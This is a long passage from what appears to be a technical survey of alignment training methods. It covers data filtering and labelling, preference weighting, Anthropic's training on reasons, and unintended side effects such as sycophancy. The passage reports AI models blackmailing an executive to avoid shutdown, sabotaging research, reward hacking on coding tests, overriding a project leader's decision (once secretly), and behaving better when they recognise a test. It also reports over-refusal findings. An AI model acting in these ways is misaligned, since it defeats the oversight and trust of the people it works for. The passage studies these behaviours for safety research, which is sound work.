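Discarding a low-scoring example is only one option. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several options during pretraining, where the unwanted examples are pieces of ordinary text. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. One set was meant to avoid offensive language, another to avoid revealing personal information, and a third to follow a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer gave each sentence or line $x$ a score $R(x)$.

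In simplified form, three of the training objectives are:

| Method | Quantity to maximise | Effect on an offensive sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | $\log\pi_\theta(x)$ if the document's average score exceeds $t$, otherwise 0 | The model never sees it if its document scores too low |
| Labelling | $\log\pi_\theta(c,x)$, where $c$ marks $x$ as good or bad | The model learns it as an example of bad text |
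| Weighting | $e^{R(x)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(x)$ | The model imitates it less strongly |

Filtering applies the all-or-nothing reward from the worked example to whole documents. Labelling keeps every document, and when the model is in use, the developer puts the "good" marker before the text the model will write.

Labelling gave the best balance overall. It cut the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and models trained this way did as well on two language tests as models with ordinary pretraining. Filtering was always the best or second-best way to reduce unwanted output. However, for personal information and code style, it reduced general capability more than any other method, as measured by the distance between the model's output distribution and that of a much larger model. Filtering did better than labelling on a benchmark that tests whether code works.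 Weighting reduced unwanted output only slightly and made the models less capable.

The formulas suggest why weighting did so badly. For offensive language, $R(x)$ is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. With $\beta = 1$, a sentence that is 90% likely to be toxic still gets 41% of the full weight, so the model still learns to write such sentences. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is about 0.01%, which is nearly the same as filtering the sentence out. A label lets the model learn from the sentence without learning to imitate it, but weighting can't do this at any value of $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for each task and still got poor results.

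These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured the trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and preserving general capability, not between harmlessness and helpfulness. A developer could apply the idea to preference pairs by keeping those on which the two values conflict and labeling which value took priority.

### Safety pretraining

Later work tested filtering on larger models and found a more serious drawback. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that classifiers had scored from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful. All the models then went through the same kind of fine-tuning, including examples of refusals, and at that point all of them refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers next fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training by accident, and measured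 how often harmful requests succeeded:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scored 1–3 added | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on text scored 4–5 added | 25.1% |
| With moral education based on the same harmful text added | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the models less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The rewritten text covered the same subjects in a different way. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. A developer can fill this gap only with new data, and the same is true of Anthropic's missing examples of good replies to harmful requests.

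A form of labelling gave the largest further gain. The researchers inserted a warning marker at 5% of the positions in harmful text, which also let them steer the model's output away from passages likely to contain the marker. The success rate fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they used the markers only in fine-tuning. This result, from a model 14 times larger, supports the 2023 finding on labels, although the researchers used the marker in addition to all the new text.

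The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. The paper's introduction reports a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but its test on 300 harmless prompts that look suspicious found none.

Filtering works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) summarises two such results. Anthropic removed material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, which lowered harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved general performance. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effect of such filtering persists through later attempts to fine-tune the model for harm. These results concern what a model knows, while Maini and colleagues measured how it responds to harmful requests. A filter can keep a model from learning how to make weapons without teaching it anything about how to respond to such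 requests.

For documents with both good and bad uses, such as chemistry texts, Young proposes lowering their sampling probability instead of deleting them. A model would compare documents in pairs, and each document's share of wins would set how often it appears in training. Young reports no experiments, and weighting performed poorly in 2023, which is a reason to test the proposal against labels first.

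Some developers now combine filtering with separate safety training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. They then used separate reinforcement learning to train one model for capability and another for safety, and trained the final model to learn from both. They left filtering for individual kinds of harm to future versions.

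### Choosing which trade-offs to train on

A label can also specify the trade-off itself. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) place an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each request and train a single model to follow the weights it gives. The title's "preferences" are these sets of weights, not preference pairs. For a set of weights $w$, the reward is the weighted sum of the scores from separate reward models.

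The developer must then decide which weights the model should practise on, which is a question about the data mix. Earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues make the distribution part of the optimisation:

$$\max_\theta\; \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

$J_w$ is the model's average reward under the weights $w$. The Dirichlet distribution, $\text{Dir}(\alpha)$, generates weights that add up to one, and $\alpha$ controls whether they tend to be balanced or extreme. At each step, the training program draws some weights, scores the model's replies under them, and shifts $\alpha$ towards the weights with the lowest scores. It then draws new weights from the shifted distribution and updates the model on those, so training concentrates on the trade-offs the model currently handles worst.

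A model with unlimited capacity would not need an adaptive distribution of weights. It could reach the best policy for every instruction however often each one appeared, as with the weights on different prompts in the worked example. But the distribution made a clear difference for Llama 2 7B, the model in these experiments. Lee and colleagues kept the rewards the same and tested three fixed distributions. The one with mostly balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness. The adaptive version matched or beat all three on both pairs of values.

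On BeaverTails prompts, with five training runs per method, the method's lowest weighted score across eleven settings of harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the best competing method. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model at each setting. On a summarisation task, however, three of the four competing methods had better worst-case scores. The rule for choosing weights may also waste training on settings where the score is low because the two values conflict too strongly for any model to score higher.

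The training procedure determines which trade-offs the model is trained on, but someone still has to choose which one to use. Lee and colleagues show how this choice changes the model's answer to a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it adds advice to check local laws and carry a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

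## Anthropic's training data that explains the reasons for a choice

Lee and colleagues' model follows whatever weights it receives, but its training doesn't explain why anyone would choose them. Most of the replies, labels and scores in the experiments so far also leave out the reasons for a choice. Anthropic's safety training for Claude now includes data that give those reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the content of such examples mattered far more than their number.

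### A gap in the safety data

The work began with a failure in the Claude 4 models of 2025, which Anthropic had tested in invented dilemmas where the model acts as an agent, reading emails and using tools to pursue a goal. In one, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company's leaders have approved a plan to shut it down, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the plan, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object openly or threaten to reveal the affair. In other dilemmas, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

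These tests put the model's assigned goal in conflict with avoiding harm to other people, so they test the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness when the model acts as an agent. The blackmail test also includes a threat to the model itself.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of harmful actions such as blackmail: safety training might have rewarded them by accident, training in other skills might have produced them, or the safety data might not have covered the situations in which they occurred. They concluded that this gap in the safety data was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When the researchers ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful actions fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had rewarded blackmail, the rate should have risen.

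Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that, without relevant safety training, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and makes the AI act as AIs do in fiction.

The prompts for reinforcement learning had the same gap. The researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of them but left the users' messages unchanged. Scores on the dilemmas then improved somewhat faster during training, even though the tools didn't help answer the requests.

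### The same decision with and without reasons

The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of them and sampled replies. A language model prompted to act as a judge then selected the replies that resisted the temptation. SFT on about 10,000 of these replies lowered the average rate of harmful actions across the three tests from 22% to 15%.

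The researchers next added a passage to the system prompt when sampling replies, then deleted it before training. The most effective passage described a model that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves the final decision to humans. They again kept only replies that resisted the temptation, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Harmful actions |
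|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct decisions with reasoning about values | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Two sample replies show the difference. In one, written without the extra passage, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system, but reasons mostly about whether the rival's hasty checks will cause accidents. In the other, written with the passage, a model under similar pressure notes that changing performance data would falsify records, and decides to document the unfair comparison and raise it through proper channels.

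This comparison held the model, the kind of dilemma and the final decision fixed. When the researchers repeated part of it with 8,000 examples in each set, the results were similar, so the number of examples does not explain the gap. In the worked example, filtering eliminates the forbidden reply because the model fits the remaining replies exactly and is then given the same prompt again. Here the test prompts were new, and training the model on its own replies, with the bad ones removed, evidently taught it little that carried over to them.

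The two sets of replies also differ in the values they express. The extra passage includes an instruction to leave decisions to humans, which would discourage blackmail even without an explanation. Kutasov and colleagues don't report training a model on replies that state the same commitments without giving reasons for them. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that improving the replies helps than that giving reasons in particular does.

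Anthropic also tried filtering with the reward model it used in reinforcement learning, which it calls the preference model. This lowered the rate of harmful actions even less than filtering with the prompted judge. Anthropic's explanation is that the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated for such situations.

A reward model trained on chats can have the same gaps as the chats, and filtering with it copies any such gaps into the new data. Switching from reward design to data selection doesn't solve this problem, because the same scores still decide what the model learns. With a prompted judge, the developer can write down what to look for in a new setting without first collecting comparisons there, as OpenAI did with its written rules. The judge's task was easier here, though, because it only had to detect one kind of misconduct, while the preference model scored the whole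 reply.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning because it let the researchers try many versions of a dataset quickly. They report that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, so the choice of situations seems to matter under either method.

### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Training on close copies of a test can raise the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the invented dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

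The researchers therefore built a dataset called "difficult advice" that looks quite different from the tests. In each example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the model what to do. The model only gives advice and doesn't face the dilemma itself.

In an example that Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, the user is responsible for cybersecurity at a regional power grid. A human must approve any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, and attackers have begun to exploit the delay. The user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a figure because the choice depends on details of the grid and belongs with the operations team, the company's leaders and perhaps regulators. It suggests letting automated systems take easily reversible steps immediately, keeping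 human approval for drastic ones, and looking for ways to speed up approval.

The dataset came from a six-step process, in which Claude did most of the writing:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Draft the user's message and the system prompt.
4. Review and improve this draft.
5. Generate a reply, with an extra passage in the system prompt that encourages agreement with the constitution.
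6. Review the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the reply to fit it better.

Three million tokens of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of the original dilemmas. Skipping the fourth step raised the rate of harmful actions to 2%, a change within the margin of error, but skipping the sixth step raised it to 19%, almost as high as before any of this training.

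A likely reason is that the unrevised replies came from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model the researchers were training. A model learns little from fine-tuning on replies it could already write. In the sixth step, Claude can compare a finished draft with the constitution and correct it, so the final reply contains something the draft lacked. It is less clear why a passage in the system prompt was enough to improve the replies to the earlier dilemmas but not the advice. Perhaps the passage changed ordinary advice less than it changed an agent's reasoning.

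The advice set was more closely related to the tests than its subject suggests. Anthropic first gave Claude a summary of the problem, in which a model takes extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The examples therefore addressed the same failure as the tests, though not in its usual setting. Still, the model trained on this set had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of dilemmas, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to the three tests.

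### Documents and stories about the constitution

Because the advice set succeeded, the researchers went on to teach the constitution more directly, through synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It divided these into several thousand subtypes and drafted documents for each. A new instance of Claude rewrote every draft, and a final scoring step removed any inconsistent with the constitution. Claude was instructed to write in varied tones, including some critical of the constitution, and not to invent facts about the outside world.

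The researchers added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Some narrate a character's thoughts as it sets boundaries or copes with self-criticism, which would be awkward in a chat. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests.

The researchers first trained a base model on the documents, then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of chats so that it would act as an assistant. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This drop is not comparable with the one from 22% to 3%, because it covers only the blackmail test and the models had received much less safety training than Claude Sonnet 4.

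Training on documents also took far more text than training on advice. A mixture of over 300 million tokens, a hundred times the size of the advice set, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling as the mixture grew to 350 million tokens.

To test whether the format mattered, the researchers turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about the model's values and the reply gives the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, but the difference was small on open-ended questions about values. The researchers think the documents worked better because pretraining has already accustomed the model to absorbing facts from documents, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

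A model could also memorise the constitution without acting on it. The experimental models that recalled it better tended to give better answers to open-ended questions and blackmail less, which is evidence against pure memorisation. But these models had generally trained on more documents, so recall itself may not have caused the improvement. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

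### Reinforcement learning after the documents

Reinforcement learning comes after these stages and could undo their effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small model on the same harmlessness tasks. One had received only general fine-tuning, and the other three had been trained on the documents and then on different chat data. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout.

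This was a favourable test, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness. It doesn't show what happens when later training rewards something else. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that documents taught compassion for animals better than chat examples did, but that this advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning. They do not claim that the methods would keep a model from learning to reward hack (exploit flaws in how training scores it) if the training tasks encouraged this. The rewards would still have to be consistent with the constitution.

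Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.3 70B programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat, and it then behaved worse in unrelated situations too. The researchers tested whether documents could prevent this spread.

Anthropic researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as models trained without the documents. The model endorsed this view, even when challenged, but became more misaligned than the others. On a combined misalignment score, where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Stating in the system prompt during reinforcement learning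 that the cheating was acceptable did prevent it from leading to broader misalignment.

A second experiment worked as intended. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. The researchers again ran the reinforcement learning with and without the documents:

| Training | Change in consequentialist answers to ethical questions |
|---|---|
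| Documents only | No substantial rise |
| Reinforcement learning only | No substantial rise |
| Documents, then reinforcement learning | Marked rise |

The documents changed how the model generalised from the same later training. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association, such as between cheating and consequentialism, more easily than they can override one from pretraining, such as between cheating and bad character. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one model in one training environment, and the two sets of documents differed in size and subject.

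A developer could use documents in the same way to influence what a model learns from examples of refusals. For instance, if the documents associate refusals with concern for the people at risk, later training on refusals might make the model more considerate as well as more cautious. Nobody has tested this case. The first experiment also suggests that asking the model about its principles would be a poor test of whether the documents had worked.

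### A priority without a number

A reward weight gives the trade-off a definite value. In the worked example, an observer who knows $h$, $c$ and $\beta$ can even recover the weight from the trained model's behaviour. At $\lambda = 1$, training multiplies the odds of a partial answer against a full one by 2.72. The formula for the optimal policy implies a reward gap of

$$r(\text{partial}) - r(\text{full}) = \beta \ln 2.72 = 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2.$$

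The table of helpfulness and harm also gives this gap as $0.6\lambda - 0.4$, so $\lambda$ must be 1. If training has converged, the same calculation gives $\lambda = 1$ on every prompt where the replies differ in harm.

A developer who trains on reasons never sets such a number. An observer could calculate an apparent weight from the model's replies to each prompt, but the weights might differ widely between prompts. This flexibility can be useful, as in the power-grid example, where Claude bases its advice on how reversible each action is and recommends different thresholds for a mild spring night and a heatwave. Reasons like these may help a model decide a case that resembles none of its training examples, whereas a reward designer would need a harm score that captured every such circumstance.

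The same reply did not give the user the threshold they asked for. Some readers may see this as proper respect for human decisions, and others as an unhelpful answer to a technical question. Kutasov and colleagues do not report an over-refusal rate for the models they trained on advice or documents, so it is unclear whether this training improved the trade-off or also made the models more cautious with ordinary users.

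The wording of the principles does not determine how a model trades off values either. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained separate copies of four open models on one value at a time, using either DPO or SFT, and then tested them on over 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict.

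For each pair of values, they measured how far training on the first moved the model toward the second. If $a$ is the model's alignment score for the second value before training and $a'$ the score afterwards, the measure is

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a} \quad\text{when } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a' - a}{a} \quad\text{when } a' < a.$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore gives 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

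Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was almost useless as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value did better, with a correlation of 0.45 out of an achievable maximum of about 0.89. The program that had compared the descriptions also did substantially better when they gave it example replies instead.

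Each of these models learned a single value, so the study does not directly test Anthropic's mixture of advice, documents and stories. But it suggests that a model's priorities are easier to predict from its training replies than from the principles behind them, though many predictions would still be wrong. One way to set the trade-offs numerically again is to choose the training replies with a weighted rubric, as Gaebler and colleagues did.

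### Anthropic's tests and newer ones

According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence for training on reasons because Anthropic trained that model on close copies of the tests. Anthropic also improved its reinforcement learning tasks and rewards before releasing Opus 4.5, so readers cannot tell from the released models' scores how much of the effect came from the new data and how much from those changes.

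Later models' pretraining data may also include descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models pretrained before the test was published. Recognising the test could matter, because the original study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, found that the model misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test than when it wrote that the situation was real. The study also noted that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use.

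All the main results come from Anthropic, which also wrote the constitution, produced the training data and designed the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' models may respond differently.

New scenarios have since found other failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a simulated AI laboratory where the model works as a research agent. It has objected to an experiment that would interfere with another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each model and counted how often the model interfered without permission:

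| Model | Interfered and told the team | Interfered secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 |

Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by searching for failures, especially in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the counts do not rank the models fairly. In these runs, the Claude models were open about what they did but often failed to leave the decision to humans, although both are priorities in the constitution. Training on reasons may have helped openness carry over to the new situation better than leaving decisions to humans. It could equally have had no effect, since GPT-5.5 behaved in much the same way.

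### OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI is also trying to teach its models values, so that they can use judgment in situations their instructions do not address while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises the company's guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

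*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to help models learn the five values. OpenAI plans to publish results later and says its current models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. It has not described the methods, so they may or may not resemble Anthropic's. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

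Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict, and objects that in many of the document's new examples, several considerations all favour the same reply. If OpenAI trained on such examples, they would give the model little information about which value should take priority in a conflict. Xu and colleagues' reward-consistent pairs have the same weakness.

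## Effects on qualities that nobody was measuring

New rewards and new data can both change qualities that the developer is not testing, such as honesty or tone, for partly different reasons.

### Why omitted qualities can decline

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the general case in which a designer cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives an optimiser a proxy objective that covers only $J < L$ of them. The attributes share limited resources, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls.

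The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

One example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four scores, for ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. As the optimiser raises those two, the system may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, a total of 20. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1, so the designer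 gains at first but ends up worse off than at the start.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the designer's loss has no limit. The argument as a whole assumes that:

- more of every attribute is better, and more of any attribute uses up the shared resources;
- the optimiser pursues the proxy as far as it will go;
- the proxy never changes;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains.

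These assumptions only partly fit language models. Some qualities compete because replies have limited room and models have limited capacity, but an answer can be both polite and correct. The KL penalty and early stopping also keep training from fully maximizing the reward. Replies with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, so a quality that the reward ignores changes only if replies with it tend to earn higher or lower rewards than those without it.

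SFT works differently because an example reply has some level of every quality, including those the developer never considered. A developer who picks replies for their warmth also trains the model on whatever level of accuracy those replies have.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either keeping the omitted attributes fixed during optimisation or revising the proxy regularly as the situation changes. In their model, doing both leads to the best possible state. The KL penalty is a crude version of the first remedy because it penalises wanted and unwanted changes alike.

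### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had tried to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective" but had relied too much on short-term feedback.

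OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

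OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can rate agreeable replies more highly, which probably made the shift larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Some invented numbers show how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this together. Suppose the starting model gives a frank reply and a flattering one equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.2:

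| Rewards in use | Frank replies |
|---|---|
| Main reward, which favours frankness by 0.20 | 73% |
| Main reward and signal A, which favours flattery by 0.15 | 56% |
| Main reward and signal B, which favours flattery by 0.10 | 62% |
| Main reward and both signals | 44% |

A developer who tests each signal separately finds that the model is still frank most of the time.

User approval is normally a sign of a good reply rather than its purpose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes the best policy stop there and never pursue the final goal. OpenAI's case was milder and less clear. The company has not published a test that separates the effect of the new reward from the effects of the changes in data and memory, so the episode is stronger evidence about the combined update than about user ratings.

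Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

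The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it partly measured the same signal the new reward had optimised. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would probably do well on it.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, then restored the earlier model over about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give long-term user satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback. It also said it would let concerns about personality, reliability, deception or hallucination block a launch even when the metrics look good. These changes revise the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, but OpenAI announced them after the harm had occurred.

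### Similar effects from warmer example replies

A developer can cause a similar problem through data alone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had a model rewrite the replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They then used SFT to train five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

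The warm models made more mistakes on questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average than that of the original models. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. The gap also widened when the user expressed sadness.

Standard tests showed almost none of this. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics barely changed, except for an 8.6-point drop in Llama 8B's knowledge score. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before. The researchers also trained two of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors. A later journal version, *Training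 language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, states the claim more cautiously.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and added a control group trained on the original replies, without any change of tone. They also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, with replies either uniformly warm or in a tone suited to the task. The share of honest answers on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, shows why the dispute is hard to settle:

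| Training replies | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| Conversations, original tone | 34% | 63% | 42% |
| Conversations, warm | 42% | 65% | 57% |
| Examples like the tests, warm | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Examples like the tests, tone suited to task | 42% | 51% | 62% |

When models were trained on the conversations, warm replies did no more damage than the originals, so much of the harm evidently came from training on data unlike the tests. But when the training examples resembled the tests, uniform warmth made all three models less honest and did worse than varied tone each time. This weakens the paper's conclusion that warmth is not the root cause. The comparison is flawed, however, because the varied set also used firm replies to teach models not to agree with false claims.

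Both studies can be right. Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations, so mismatched data could do more damage. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style control on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

In a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment, Shi and colleagues also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for empathy. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. Training for warmth can therefore have harmful side effects whether it uses data or rewards, although a single run is not enough to tell which method makes them larger.

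### From a personality reward into later training data

A reward's side effect can also outlast the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per reply as the rest of ChatGPT did. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

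OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in replies to those prompts, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instructions. A model with limited capacity may treat different prompts alike, as in the worked example.

The habit then probably passed into training data. OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later SFT, and the SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI did not report training a version without those examples, so the evidence for this step is circumstantial.

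Removing the reward was not enough, so OpenAI also filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to search for. A habit of agreeing with users could spread the same way, from a reward into sampled replies and then into the next model's training examples, but searching for particular words would not be enough to filter it out.

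### Compassion for animals after further training

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, applied both methods to a value that later training ignored. They started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic texts, then trained copies of it for helpfulness or coding. For SFT they used 5,000 examples from Dolly, a set of general instructions with replies, or from Magicoder, a set of coding problems. For reinforcement learning they used 1,500 prompts from a different helpfulness collection or from Magicoder. A language model graded the results:

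| Further training | Compassion for animals | General moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | Not tested |
| SFT, helpfulness | 35.7% | 52.3% |
| SFT, coding | 65.2% | 51.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness | 15.4% | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, coding | 30.3% | 25.9% |

The compassion scores come from 30 questions in English, and the moral reasoning scores from 201 questions in English, Malay and Hindi. In one compassion question, a farmer asks about culling wild horses that are damaging the pasture. The model trained on Dolly gave advice on culling, fencing and permits, with a price per head. The model trained on code also recommended culling, but it mentioned fertility control, rehoming and the ethical difficulties.

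Training for helpfulness reduced compassion more than training on coding did, both with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with reinforcement learning. After SFT, the coding model also scored higher on 84 questions in other languages, with 48.6% against 22.9% for the helpfulness model. Seawell and colleagues recommend coding as the safer kind of further training, but their results support this only for SFT, because reinforcement learning on coding problems halved the compassion score.

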